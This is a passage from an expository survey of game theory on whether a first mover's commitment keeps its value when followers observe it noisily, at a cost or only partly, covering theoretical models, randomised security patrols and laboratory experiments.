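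All this depends on the price being secret. Suppose the follower in the machine example can see the price, and the players play the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium for whatever price the supplier sets. If the price rises from 0 to 0.5, the follower answers the signal C with F 4% of the time instead of 18%. This makes L more attractive relative to C and offsets the higher price. The leader still buys the machine in 38 games out of 39, because that frequency depends only on the noise and the follower's payoffs. The supplier can therefore charge up to 0.65 without losing sales, and this limit approaches 1 as the noise vanishes.

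The same argument applies if the supplier is a delegate. Suppose only one manager is tough enough to carry out L, and that manager names a fee that rivals cannot see. If rivals observe the appointment with slight noise, the manager cannot profit from being tough.

### A buyer who cannot credibly refuse

In the machine example, noise hurts the supplier but not the leader. Bhaskar's *Dynamic Countervailing Power under Public and Private Monitoring* (2013) describes a market in which the player trying to commit loses everything. A buyer wants one unit of a good in each of two periods and values each unit at 1. Two sellers each have one unit, which is worth nothing to them unsold.

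If both sellers can see what the buyer does, the buyer can refuse to buy in the first period. Both sellers then have a unit left and only one chance to sell it, so they compete the price down to zero. The buyer gets a payoff of 1 in every equilibrium.

Suppose a seller knows whether it has made a sale itself but gets only a noisy signal of whether its rival has. The buyer's payoff is then 0 in every equilibrium, including mixed ones, however accurate the signal is. Bhaskar proves this by considering what the buyer might do in the first period.

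Suppose the buyer is certain to buy. A seller that has not made a sale concludes that its rival has, and dismisses any signal to the contrary. It expects to be the only seller left, so it charges 1 in the second period. The buyer could not lower that price by refusing to buy, so the other seller can charge 1 in the first period as well.

Suppose instead that the buyer is certain not to buy. Both sellers then expect to compete in the second period, so they will charge nothing. But one of them could offer its unit in the first period for slightly less than 1. The buyer would accept, because the other seller would not realise that anything had changed and would still charge nothing later.

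The remaining possibility is that the buyer randomises, for example between buying from seller A and not buying. A could make the sale certain by cutting its price slightly, so A must be indifferent between selling now and waiting, and the buyer must be indifferent too. Since only 1 unit of value is left in the second period, both can be indifferent only if a buyer who has bought from A gains nothing from B later, so B must always charge 1. But B knows that A may still have its unit and will sometimes charge less to avoid losing the sale, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out randomising between both sellers and not buying.

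The mixed-strategy reply to Bagwell is limited because it requires the leader to be indifferent, and someone who can set a price in secret may have both the ability and the incentive to end that indifference.

### Leaders with private reasons

The follower would have a more robust reason to heed the signal if something other than mixed strategies made it uncertain about the leader. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studied a leader with private information. If that information affects what the leader does, the follower cannot be sure of the leader's action in advance, even if every type of leader plays a pure strategy. The follower can then learn something from the signal, and the leader can influence the follower by changing its own action.

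A version of the duopoly shows how private information and noise trade off. Suppose the leader's unit cost varies around its usual level and only the leader knows it. The follower sees a signal equal to the leader's output plus an error, and both the cost and the error are normally distributed. The follower estimates the leader's output by taking a weighted average of the output it expected and the signal, with weight *w* on the signal. In the equilibrium where the leader's output is linear in its cost, a leader with the usual cost makes 12/(3 − *w*) units. This is 4 units if the follower ignores the signal and 6 if it trusts the signal completely.

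The weight *w* depends only on how widely the leader's cost varies compared with the error in the signal. If *r* is the standard deviation of the cost divided by that of the error, then r² = w(2 − w)²/(1 − w).

| Spread of cost relative to error (r) | Weight on the signal (w) | Output at the usual cost | Profit at the usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 16 |
| 0.63 | 10% | 4.14 | 16.3 |
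| 1.5 | 50% | 4.8 | 17.3 |
| 3.3 | 90% | 5.71 | 17.96 |
| No error | 100% | 6 | 18 |

Halving the error has the same effect on the weight as doubling the spread of the leader's costs. The leader regains its full advantage as the error shrinks to zero, provided its costs vary, but loses the advantage as that variation shrinks to zero if there is any error. Bagwell's theorem describes the extreme case in which the follower knows everything about the leader except its action. When the leader has even a little private information, a sufficiently accurate signal preserves most of the commitment value without requiring anyone to randomise.

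It matters what the private information is about. Kim notes that Maggi considered only information that does not directly affect the follower's payoff, such as the leader's own cost. If the leader knows more about demand than the follower does, the follower may also take a large output as a sign that the market is strong. The follower then has a reason to expand as well as a reason to cut back, and the leader may or may not keep its first-mover advantage.

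## Followers who may not look: costly and occasional observation (2004 to 2024)

In the models of Bagwell and Maggi, the follower gets its signal for free. In practice, a rival may have to pay a lawyer to obtain a contract or an analyst to work out what it implies. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower who can pay to see exactly what the leader has done and who otherwise sees nothing. The main result, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise it, is that commitment loses all its value in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the cost.

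In their two-by-two game, a follower who is sure the leader will play L does not pay to look and plays F, so the leader can switch to C unnoticed and get 10 instead of 7. A follower who is sure of C does not pay to look either, and (C, C) is an equilibrium. This is Bagwell's argument applied to a perfect signal that the follower would have to buy.

The follower can decide whether to look either before or after the leader moves, and the timing makes no difference as long as the leader cannot see that decision. If the follower could publicly rule out looking, it would, because it gets 6 from (C, C) and only 2 from (L, F).

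### The mixed equilibrium with a cost of looking

Looking becomes worthwhile if the leader sometimes plays C. Suppose the leader does so with probability *q*, and a follower who does not look plays F. Looking lets the follower answer C with C and get 6 instead of 4, but it changes nothing when the leader has played L. Looking is therefore worth 2*q*, and the follower is willing to look some of the time if *q* = *k*/2.

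The leader gets 7 from L, because the follower plays F whether it looks or not. The leader gets 6 from C if the follower looks and 10 if it doesn't. C therefore also averages 7 when the follower looks three quarters of the time, so the leader is willing to randomise too.

In another mixed equilibrium, a follower who does not look plays C. Looking then benefits the follower only when the leader has played L, by raising the follower's payoff from 1 to 2. The leader plays L with probability *k*, and the follower looks two thirds of the time. With a looking cost of 0.1, the three equilibria are as follows.

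| | Leader plays C | Follower looks | Follower's action if it does not look | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that keeps the commitment value | 5% | 75% | F | 7 | 2.1 |
| Second mixed equilibrium | 90% | 67% | C | 6 | 5.5 |
| (C, C) | 100% | 0% | C | 6 | 6 |

An observation cost hurts the leader less than noise, which sometimes leads the follower to punish a leader who has kept its commitment. When looking is costly but accurate, a follower who looks sees the truth, and one who does not look assumes the leader has kept its commitment. The leader therefore keeps the full commitment value until *k* reaches 2/3, the most that looking can be worth to the follower in this game. Above that, only (C, C) remains.

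In the first equilibrium, the follower does slightly better when looking costs more, because the leader then plays C more often. The follower's payoff is 2 + *k*.

### When the leader can choose any output

The mixed-strategy reply fails in many standard models of markets. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that if the follower faces even a small cost of observing the leader's action, both sides get the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable. Their examples include the Stackelberg duopoly and markets where firms set prices for differentiated products.

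*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, an earlier paper by Morgan and Várdy (2005), explains why. In these games the leader's payoff is *strictly concave*, which means that the leader does better by choosing the midpoint between two actions than by tossing a coin between them.

In the duopoly, suppose the follower looks three quarters of the time and otherwise makes 3 units. If the leader tosses a coin to choose between 4.8 and 6 units, it earns 18 either way, but it earns 18.225 by making 5.4 units for certain. Whatever the follower does, some single output earns the leader more than any lottery. The leader therefore chooses that output, and the follower can work out what it is without paying to look. Once the follower stops looking, each firm goes back to making 4 units.

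The two-by-two game avoids this problem only because the leader has no action between C and L. In a duopoly with a finite number of outputs, a follower that does not look loses profit equal to a quarter of the variance of the leader's output. If the leader could produce only in steps of a tenth of a unit, it could randomise between two neighbouring outputs, such as 5.9 and 6, but knowing which one it had chosen would be worth at most about 0.0006 to a follower that earns about 9. If looking cost more than that, the Cournot outcome would return. Commitment therefore survives in finite games when the cost of looking is small enough, but the highest cost it can survive can be minute if the leader has many similar actions.

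The same reasoning applies to an owner who appoints a manager. If the rival has to pay to read the manager's contract, and the manager doesn't know whether the rival has paid, then choosing the bonus amounts to choosing the manager's output. One bonus is best for the owner, and the rival can work it out without reading the contract. The best bonus is therefore zero, as it was when nobody could read the contract. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to other indirect commitments, which economists have used to explain how a firm's decisions in one market affect its rivals in another.

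### Errors that give the follower a reason to look

The same paper found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. It uses *quantal response equilibrium*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and everyone correctly anticipates how often the others choose each action. In the usual *logit* version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where *u* is its expected payoff and λ measures how accurately players choose. If λ is zero, players choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

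A leader's mistakes can give the follower a reason to look, just as a lottery over outputs can. If the leader in the duopoly aims for a particular output but misses it with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, looking is worth 0.0625 to the follower. If looking costs 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.2 is enough to cover the cost. Mistakes are a sturdier basis for commitment than a lottery because they don't require the leader to be indifferent between outputs.

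Experience should reduce mistakes, though, and a leader that stopped making them would lose its advantage. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, suggests why accuracy may stop improving. In some games, greater accuracy makes how players adjust to one another unstable, and Compte defines the barrier to learning as the highest accuracy players can reach before this happens. Compte applies the idea to auctions and several well-known experimental games, so it is unclear whether such a barrier would protect a commitment.

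### Contests, tournaments and partial inspection

Morgan and Várdy's 2005 paper is mainly about contests like the one between Baik and Kim's two clients, but without the lawyers. Suppose the prize is worth 150 to the favourite and 100 to the underdog, and each side's chance of winning is again its share of the total effort.

| | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
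|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 36 | 24 | 54 | 16 |
| Favourite moves first, underdog sees its effort | 56.25 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| Underdog moves first, favourite sees its effort | 33.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Each side does better moving first than moving at the same time as the other, but both do best if the underdog moves first. The underdog then makes a modest effort, and the favourite can win comfortably without a large one. Economists had concluded that if the two sides could choose when to move, the underdog would move first and the favourite would wait.

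Morgan and Várdy prove that this arrangement breaks down if looking has any cost. The payoffs return to 54 and 16, even if each side can see for free that the other has moved and pays only to learn the other's level of effort. The favourite, who is the follower here, loses 12.7, while the underdog loses only 0.7. In the duopoly, by contrast, the follower gains from the cost of looking because it earns more in the Cournot outcome.

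Commitment survives in what Morgan and Várdy call a tournament, where the leader's result depends on both effort and luck, and the follower can pay to see that result. A long jumper who knows how hard a rival will try still doesn't know how far the rival will jump, and may want to adjust their own effort to the distance. If the cost of looking is low enough, the follower always looks, and the leader keeps the full commitment value without randomising. Lobbying is closer to a contest, since a group may find out what its opponents have spent but cannot tell how well the money has worked until the legislature votes.

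In all these models, the follower sees either everything or nothing. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower decides how accurate a signal to buy. For example, a litigant chooses how much to spend investigating the other side. Greater precision costs more, and the cost of perfect precision is unlimited.

Pelosse finds that when precision costs little and the leader is the favourite, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the leader earns more than it would if the follower could see its effort for free. In the example above, it would earn more than 56.25. The leader usually makes its Stackelberg effort but occasionally a slightly greater one. The follower has to allow for the greater effort whatever signal it sees, so it makes less effort itself.

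This result is open to doubt. In Pelosse's model, the leader has a trusted party choose the effort by lottery, but the follower cannot see whether the leader has done so. Pelosse argues that the lottery is better for the leader than any fixed effort because a follower facing a fixed effort would stop buying signals. But a follower who expected the lottery would keep buying signals even if the leader secretly dropped it. Unless something prevents the leader from doing this, Morgan and Várdy's objection to lotteries seems to apply here too.

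### Observation that sometimes fails

Sometimes whether the follower sees the leader's action depends on chance rather than the follower's choice. For example, a contract may leak, or an inspection may fail. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a follower who sees the leader's action correctly with probability *p*, the *observation probability*, and otherwise sees nothing. The follower knows whether it has seen the action, but the leader knows only *p*.

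Suppose everyone expects the leader to play C. A follower who sees nothing plays C, so a leader who switches to L gets 7 if the follower sees the switch and 4 if not. If the follower sees it with probability *p*, the leader gets 4 + 3*p* on average, which is no better than the 6 from playing C as long as *p* is at most 2/3.

Now suppose everyone expects L. A follower who sees nothing plays F, so a leader who switches to C gets 6 if the follower sees the switch and 10 if not. The leader's average payoff from switching is 10 − 4*p*, which is no better than 7 if *p* is at least 3/4.

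| Observation probability | Equilibrium | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | (C, C) | 6 |
| Between 2/3 and 3/4 | Leader plays C one third of the time | 12*p* − 2 |
| Above 3/4 | (L, F) | 7 |

In the middle range, a follower who sees nothing plays C with probability (3 − 4*p*)/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.7, it plays C two thirds of the time and the leader earns 6.4.

A missing reading does much less harm than a wrong one. In the same game, commitment has no value if more than one signal in seven is wrong, but if one reading in five is missing, the leader keeps the full value, without a lottery, in the only equilibrium. This is because a reading that arrives, unlike a noisy signal, proves what the leader did, so even a follower who was certain the leader had done something else will act on it.

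It also matters which action is hard to see. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite a 2008 paper by Anders and Odile Poulsen in which the follower is more likely to see one action than the other. In the two-by-two game, the leader will keep playing L as long as the follower would see C at least three quarters of the time, even if it never sees L. The chance of seeing L matters for getting the leader to play L in the first place, because expectations of C can persist unless the follower would see L more than two thirds of the time. A leader who could play C and pass it off as a failed inspection would therefore lose its commitment to L.

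When the leader can choose any output, there are no sharp thresholds. In the duopoly, the leader makes 12/(3 − *p*) units, which rises steadily from 4 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The formula is the same as in the private-cost version of Maggi's model, except that the observation probability replaces the weight the follower puts on its signal. If *p* is one half, the leader earns 17.28 and keeps 64% of the commitment value. If the follower could instead pay a tiny fee to see the leader's output whenever it liked, the leader would earn nothing extra. The leader therefore does better when the follower sometimes sees its output without choosing to than when the follower can always pay to see it.

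### Whether a follower's curiosity is enough

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use this model to argue that commitment is less fragile than Bagwell and Várdy suggest. They first measure what information is worth to the follower by comparing two followers in the same equilibrium, one who has seen the leader's action and one who has not, when the leader does not know which it is facing. Comparing the game in which the follower can see the action with the game in which it cannot would not measure this, because the leader's knowledge that the follower can see lowers the follower's payoff from 6 to 2.

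By this measure, information is worth nothing in a pure equilibrium, because both followers already know what the leader will do. In the mixed equilibrium for *p* between 2/3 and 3/4, the informed follower gets 10/3 on average and the uninformed one gets 8/3, so information is worth 2/3.

The authors then point out that real followers are never completely sure about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. A follower in doubt would pay something to see what the leader has done, which gives the leader a reason to influence what the follower sees. In the abstract, they describe a positive value of information as sufficient for commitment to have value. Their argument supports the weaker claim that a positive value is necessary when the follower can ignore the information or choose not to acquire it.

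The game with a cost of looking shows that it is not sufficient for the information to be worth something to the follower. In the second mixed equilibrium, the follower pays to look two thirds of the time, yet the leader earns only 6. The leader nearly always plays C, and the follower looks in order to catch the rare L. Playing L gains the leader nothing on average because the follower plays C whenever it does not look.

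Whether the follower looks also depends on how much it doubts its expectation. When looking costs 0.1, a follower that expects L will look only if it thinks the chance of C is above 5%, and one that expects C will look only if it thinks the chance of L is above 10%.

But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's conclusion can hold if followers have doubt in both directions. Suppose that 12% of leaders always play L and 6% always play C. Whatever the remaining leaders do, looking is worth at least 0.12 to the follower, so with a cost of 0.1 it always looks. The remaining leaders then all play L, because they get 7 from L and 6 from C. No leader is indifferent, and (C, C) is no longer an equilibrium. Their conclusion therefore holds in this game if followers have enough doubt relative to the cost of looking, but the old problem returns with less doubt or a higher cost.

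### Patrols with a random schedule

In the games above, the follower tries to find out which action the leader took. An attacker planning to rob or bomb a building may instead learn how often guards protect each entrance, without knowing where they will be on a particular day. The defender can then commit to a *randomised schedule*, which assigns a probability to each possible patrol. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) lists real systems that do this, beginning in 2007, for airport security, air marshals, port patrols, ticket inspections and patrols against poachers. The usual justification is that the defender acts every day, while the attacker can watch for weeks before acting once.

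A leader can gain more by committing to probabilities than by committing to one action. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's game, suppose the follower can see that the leader will play L with a probability just above 2/3 but cannot see which action the leader takes. The follower then plays F, and the leader gets almost 8 on average, compared with 7 from committing to L.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in two-player games, committing to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than in any Nash or *correlated equilibrium* of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and both are willing to follow the advice. For generic payoffs, the leader's payoff in the commitment game is also unique, which largely removes the problem of choosing between equilibria. The guarantee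 does not extend to games with three or more players. The published version, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, also covers games with ties.

If attackers do not watch, the defender may have committed to the wrong schedule. In the game above, a follower who cannot see the probabilities will expect C, and the leader has no reason to play anything else. But Dmytro Korzhyk and co-authors showed in 2011 that in a broad class of security games, any schedule that is best for the defender when attackers observe it is also a Nash equilibrium strategy when they do not. The main condition is that if one patrol can cover a set of targets, the defender can also send it to cover only some of them.

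A small example shows why. A guard can protect one of two buildings, and an attacker chooses one to attack. The attack fails if the guard is there. If an attack on the first building succeeds, the defender loses 8 and the attacker gains 4. If an attack on the second succeeds, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2.

If the guard is at the first building two thirds of the time, attacking either building is worth 4/3 to the attacker. A defender whose schedule is visible should guard the first building slightly more often than that, so that the attacker chooses the second, and the defender loses about 2 on average. If the schedule is invisible, the defender should still guard the first building two thirds of the time, because otherwise the attacker would prefer one building and the defender would want to move the guard there.

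The defender therefore doesn't need to know whether it is being watched, although its losses may still depend on this. In the equilibrium without observation, the attacker chooses the first building with probability 3/11, and the defender's average loss is 2.18 instead of 2. Korzhyk and co-authors also found that the two kinds of schedule can fail to match when an attacker can strike several targets.

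*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in other two-player games, leaving aside those with ties, if the leader's best commitment among all lotteries over its actions is a single action, then that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the leader would have a better action against the same response. It could improve on the original commitment by committing to play that action a small fraction of the time, which wouldn't change what the follower does. Such a commitment doesn't have to be visible, provided the follower expects it.

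The defender does need to hide the outcome of each day's draw. If a guard picks one of two equally valuable doors by tossing a coin, a thief who knows only the odds succeeds half the time, while one who follows a tip-off that is right 80% of the time succeeds 80% of the time. *2 × 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations* (2023) proves that in two-by-two games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a noisy view of the leader's actual action either helps the follower or makes no difference. The follower does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, and at most as well as if the leader had to commit to a single visible action.

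### Commitments that are visible only in part

A follower who watches for a long time may still not see everything the leader does. An attacker might see whether a guard is at the front gate but, if not, be unable to tell which of two rooms the guard is in. Conitzer models this by sorting the leader's actions into groups. The follower can learn how often the leader chooses from each group, but not which actions it chooses within the group. Switching between actions in the same group is an *undetectable deviation*, a change in what the leader or its delegate will do that leaves everything the opponent observes unchanged. The leader can therefore commit to how often it uses each group, but within a group it will do whatever suits it best.

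Conitzer gives the following example, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Leader plays b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Leader plays d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

The leader does best with *a* whatever the follower does, so without observation the follower plays B and the leader gets 2. If the follower can see the exact probabilities, the leader commits to playing *a* and *b* with equal probability. This makes the follower just willing to play A, and the leader gets 6.5.

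If the follower cannot tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*, a promise to play *b* is worthless, because the leader would secretly play *a* instead. But the leader can still commit to playing either *c* or *d* half the time. In the best arrangement, the leader plays *a* and *d* equally often, the follower plays A and B equally often, and the leader gets 3.5. The leader is willing to play *d*, even though *a* is always better for it, because the follower would notice if it played *c* or *d* less often.

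The follower has to play B half the time to keep the leader from switching from *d* to *c*. If it played A more often, the leader would prefer *c* and would switch without the follower noticing. The follower would then want to play B all the time.

| What the follower can tell apart | Leader's best commitment | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always *a* | 2 |
| Only whether the action is in the group *a*, *b* or the group *c*, *d* | *a* and *d*, half each | 3.5 |
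| The two groups, and *c* from *d* | *a* and *d*, half each | 5.5 |
| All four actions | *a* and *b*, half each | 6.5 |

The leader's commitment is the same in the third row as in the second, but the follower can now safely play A all the time because it would see the leader switch to *c*. In this model, extra visibility can never lower the leader's best payoff, since it only removes deviations the leader could have made in secret.

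With full observation, a computer can efficiently find the leader's best commitment even in large games. Conitzer proves that with partial observation the problem is NP-hard even if each group contains only two actions, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. This led Conitzer to consider adding a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each side and afterwards reveals what it told the leader. The follower can then check over time whether the leader chose from the group containing the recommended action, although the leader can still choose a different action within that group.

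## What people do in experiments (1998 to 2025)

When a commitment is hard to see, the game often has one equilibrium in which the leader keeps its advantage and another in which the leader loses it. Economists have had students play such games for money to find out which equilibrium is closer to what people do.

### Bagwell's game with students

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's argument at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Their game has the same structure as Bagwell's example. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

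| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays C** | 3.20, 4.80 | 6.40, 3.20 |
| **Leader plays L** | 1.60, 0.80 | 4.80, 2.40 |

The commitment value is 1.60 (4.80 minus 3.20). No outcome pays both players the same amount, and the two main outcomes are about equally unequal. Huck and Müller chose the payoffs this way so that fairness concerns would not drive the results.

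The first three sessions had 40 economics undergraduates each. Half were leaders throughout and half were followers. The follower's signal of the leader's choice was always right in one session, right 99% of the time in another, and right 90% of the time in the third. Each student played five rounds, each against a different opponent.

In the treatments with noise, each leader stuck a note recording their choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the outside. The follower wrote a response on the sealed envelope and then opened it. Everyone therefore knew the noise rate and could see that the errors were real. Because play with 10% noise was still changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 students and ten rounds.

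| Signal | Leaders who played L: first round | Last round | All rounds | Followers who answered signal L with F | Followers who answered signal C with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 75% | 70% | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| Right 99% of the time | 65% | 95% | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Right 90% of the time, five rounds | 35% | 70% | 51% | 94% | 85% |
| Right 90% of the time, ten rounds | 27% | 82% | 71% | 93% | 92% |

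In Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and always play C. In the noisy sessions, followers who received the signal L played C only about 8% of the time. Followers who saw for certain that the leader had played L chose C slightly more often.

Noise discouraged leaders from committing at first. In the first of five rounds, 35% committed with 10% noise, compared with 75% when the signal was always right (p = 0.01). But the share with 10% noise had doubled by the fifth round (p = 0.04). With 1% noise, it rose from 65% to 95%, a borderline significant change (p = 0.07). In the published study of 2000, Huck and Müller report four versions of the game and also find no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

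Oddly, fewer leaders committed by the end when the signal was perfect than when it was slightly noisy. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, suspected boredom. The students understood the game without noise after two rounds, and some then seemed to switch to C for variety. Only three of the 23 choices of C in that session could be explained by a bad experience with L. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that a little noise helps the leader.

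### Why the signal was worth believing

Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players might have reached the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, in which leaders play L 99% of the time with 1% noise and 90% of the time with 10% noise. In the last round, 19 of 20 leaders played L with 1% noise, and 9 of 11 did with 10% noise in the longer session. Neither result differs significantly from the prediction, but with so few leaders, the test could have detected only large differences. Nine out of 11 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 75%.

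The followers fit this equilibrium less well. In it, they answer a signal of C with F about 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% of the time with 10% noise, which keeps leaders indifferent between L and C. Huck and Müller could not reject these rates, but they tested only the final rounds, in which followers saw the signal C five times. Over all rounds with 10% noise, followers saw it 84 times and answered with F ten times, or 12%.

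Followers were right to believe a signal of C. Leaders chose C in 39% of these games, so 75 of the 84 signals of C were correct. In this game, a follower should act on a signal of C whenever leaders play C more often than the signal is wrong, which they did in 19 of the 20 noisy rounds.

Given how followers responded with 10% noise, L was worth about 4.34 marks on average to leaders and C about 3.84. Leaders therefore had a reason to commit, whereas in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium they are indifferent between L and C. The data look more like Adolph's model, in which the leader sometimes plays C by mistake and the follower therefore trusts the signal.

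In the ten-round session, two people were enough to produce this effect. They were the only leaders who played C in the last three rounds, and they explained afterwards that C seemed less risky because a leader who plays it cannot get the lowest payoff, 1.60. With two leaders like this among the 11, a signal of C is right two times in three. Their caution gave followers a reason to act on the signal, which made it worthwhile for the other nine leaders to commit.

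Huck and Müller offered a simpler explanation: followers take the signal at face value, and leaders learn that they do. The experiment cannot distinguish this from careful Bayesian reasoning, because both lead to the same choices when leaders play C this often. A test that could would need leaders who chose the other action so reliably that most signals of C were false. A follower who took signals at face value would still answer C with C, while one who reasoned as Bagwell did would play F.

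Leaders did most of the learning. In the first round with 10% noise, 11 of the 13 followers who saw the signal L already answered it with F. In Oechssler and Schlag's models, a population near the Cournot outcome stays there because most followers ignore the signal. In the experiment, most followers believed the signal from the start, so leaders soon found that commitment raised their payoffs. Ten rounds are too few to show whether followers would start ignoring the signal after a long run of kept commitments.

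Followers might also have deferred to whoever moved first. Other experiments had found that the order of moves can affect play even when the second player learns nothing about the first player's choice. Müller, in *The quality of the signal matters*, ruled out deference as the explanation for the Berlin results by finding that they depended on the quality of the signal and not on knowing who had moved first.

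### Markets in which punishment is cheap

Leaders gained less when firms had more outputs to choose from. *Noisy leadership* (Güth, Müller and Spiegel, 2006) studied duopolies in which each firm had 20 possible outputs. The follower either saw the leader's output exactly or saw nothing, as in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's model. The leader's advantage was smaller than predicted and grew only weakly with the probability that the follower saw its output.

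Followers who did not see the leader's output tried to predict it and responded well to their prediction. Those who saw it tended to produce slightly more than was best for them. Güth, Müller and Spiegel interpret the extra output as punishment. They think that followers regard the equal Cournot outcome as fair and resent a leader who takes more, and that leaders hold back because they expect to be punished.

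A follower who overreacts slightly can wipe out the leader's gain from moving first. In the duopoly used earlier, a follower who answers the leader's 6 units with 3⅓ units instead of 3 cuts the leader's profit from 18 to the Cournot level of 16, and loses only about 0.11 of its own 9. In Huck and Müller's two-by-two game, by contrast, followers had to give up two thirds of their own payoff to punish a leader for playing L, which may be why so few did.

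Leaders do not do much better when followers always see their output, so imperfect observation is probably not the main reason for their weak advantage. *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?* (Hildenbrand 2010) surveys these experiments. In one, 134 students played ten rounds of a quantity game, some choosing simultaneously and others in turn. Theory predicted 8 units each when firms chose simultaneously, but 12 for the leader and 6 for the follower when the follower saw the leader's output. Among students who met a new opponent each round, leaders mostly produced fewer than 12 units and followers typically produced more than 6.

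In another experiment in the survey, 70 students played a market game in which each firm first announced whether it would produce early or late. When one firm led and the other could see its output, the leader produced more than the Cournot output but less than the Stackelberg output. Both the leader and the follower earned less than firms that chose their outputs at the same time.

An experiment on price competition gives some support to the fairness explanation. Hildenbrand describes a study of 120 students in which theory predicted that the leader would earn 58 and the follower 68, against 53 each if they set prices at the same time. The follower gains more than the leader, so has little to resent. When students met a new opponent each round, median prices over the last five rounds matched the Stackelberg prediction.

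Huck and Müller's success with two outputs probably owes more to the particular payoffs than to fewer choices making the game easier to understand. In a related quantity experiment, in which firms could decide when to commit, Stackelberg outcomes were rare both with 13 possible outputs and with only three.

### Followers who had to pay to look

Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, tested games in which the follower can pay to observe the leader's action accurately. In theory, even a tiny observation cost destroys the value of commitment in every pure-strategy equilibrium, but a mixed equilibrium preserves it. In the experiment, leaders kept most of their advantage when the cost was low and lost it when the cost was high.

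The followers looked less often as the price of looking rose, so they were not playing the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, they would look equally often at any price low enough to sustain it, because how often they look has to keep the leader indifferent. This behavior fits models in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. A higher price makes looking a worse choice, so fewer followers look, and more leaders can play C without being seen.

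### Delegates in bargaining

Fershtman and Gneezy tested delegation in an *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether using the delegate was mandatory or optional.

Blame may explain this gain. Commitment cannot, because an offer in an ultimatum game is final whoever makes it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments in *Shifting the Blame*, people could choose a fair or an unfair division or let someone else choose, and others could then punish them. Delegating shifted responsibility for the result, which gave people a strong motive to delegate. In an ultimatum game, a responder who blames the delegate for a low offer may be less eager to punish the proposer by refusing it.

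Responders, by contrast, did worse when they used a delegate on a secret contract, although by Katz's argument the outcome should not have changed. A plausible reason is that responders already have a kind of commitment when they bargain in person, because people often refuse insulting offers out of anger and proposers know it. A delegate who is less likely to take offence removes that threat, and a contract the proposer cannot see cannot replace it.

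Instructions also affect how a delegate chooses among the permitted actions. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set a limit on what an intermediary could offer. After accounting for the offers this ruled out automatically, intermediaries treated the limit much as they treated a nonbinding statement of the proposer's preferred offer. They seem to have read it as a hint about the proposer's wishes. An opponent who sees only the formal limit may therefore misjudge what a human delegate will do within it.

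In a 2025 study of ultimatum bargaining by Chlass and Miettinen, people bargaining for themselves could commit in advance, and backing down was either impossible or prohibitively costly. The bargainers exploited their commitments less than theory predicts.

### Owners who left out the bonus

In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners in a Cournot duopoly chose between two contracts for their managers, one that paid for profit alone and one that added a sales bonus. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, but they rarely did.

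This was a sensible choice because, when the two firms had different contracts, managers did not choose the outputs that theory predicts, and the bonus did not bring the owner the expected gain. In the earlier duopoly, a public bonus of 3 per unit raises the owner's profit from 16 to 18 if the rival cuts its output from 4 units to 3. If the rival stays at 4, the owner earns only 13.75. The bonus raises the owner's profit only if the rival produces less than about 3.5 units. Rivals who overreact to a leader's output, as in the experiments on quantity competition, could easily make the bonus unprofitable.

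Some of the evidence on incentive pay supports the theory. In *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, owners could base their managers' pay on a mix of profit and revenue or on a mix of their own firm's profit and the rival's, and the results confirmed some of the theory's predictions. Bloomfield found that large American firms added revenue-based pay after a disclosure rule, which suggests that experienced owners may use such contracts more readily than students do.

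### Experts, high stakes and software

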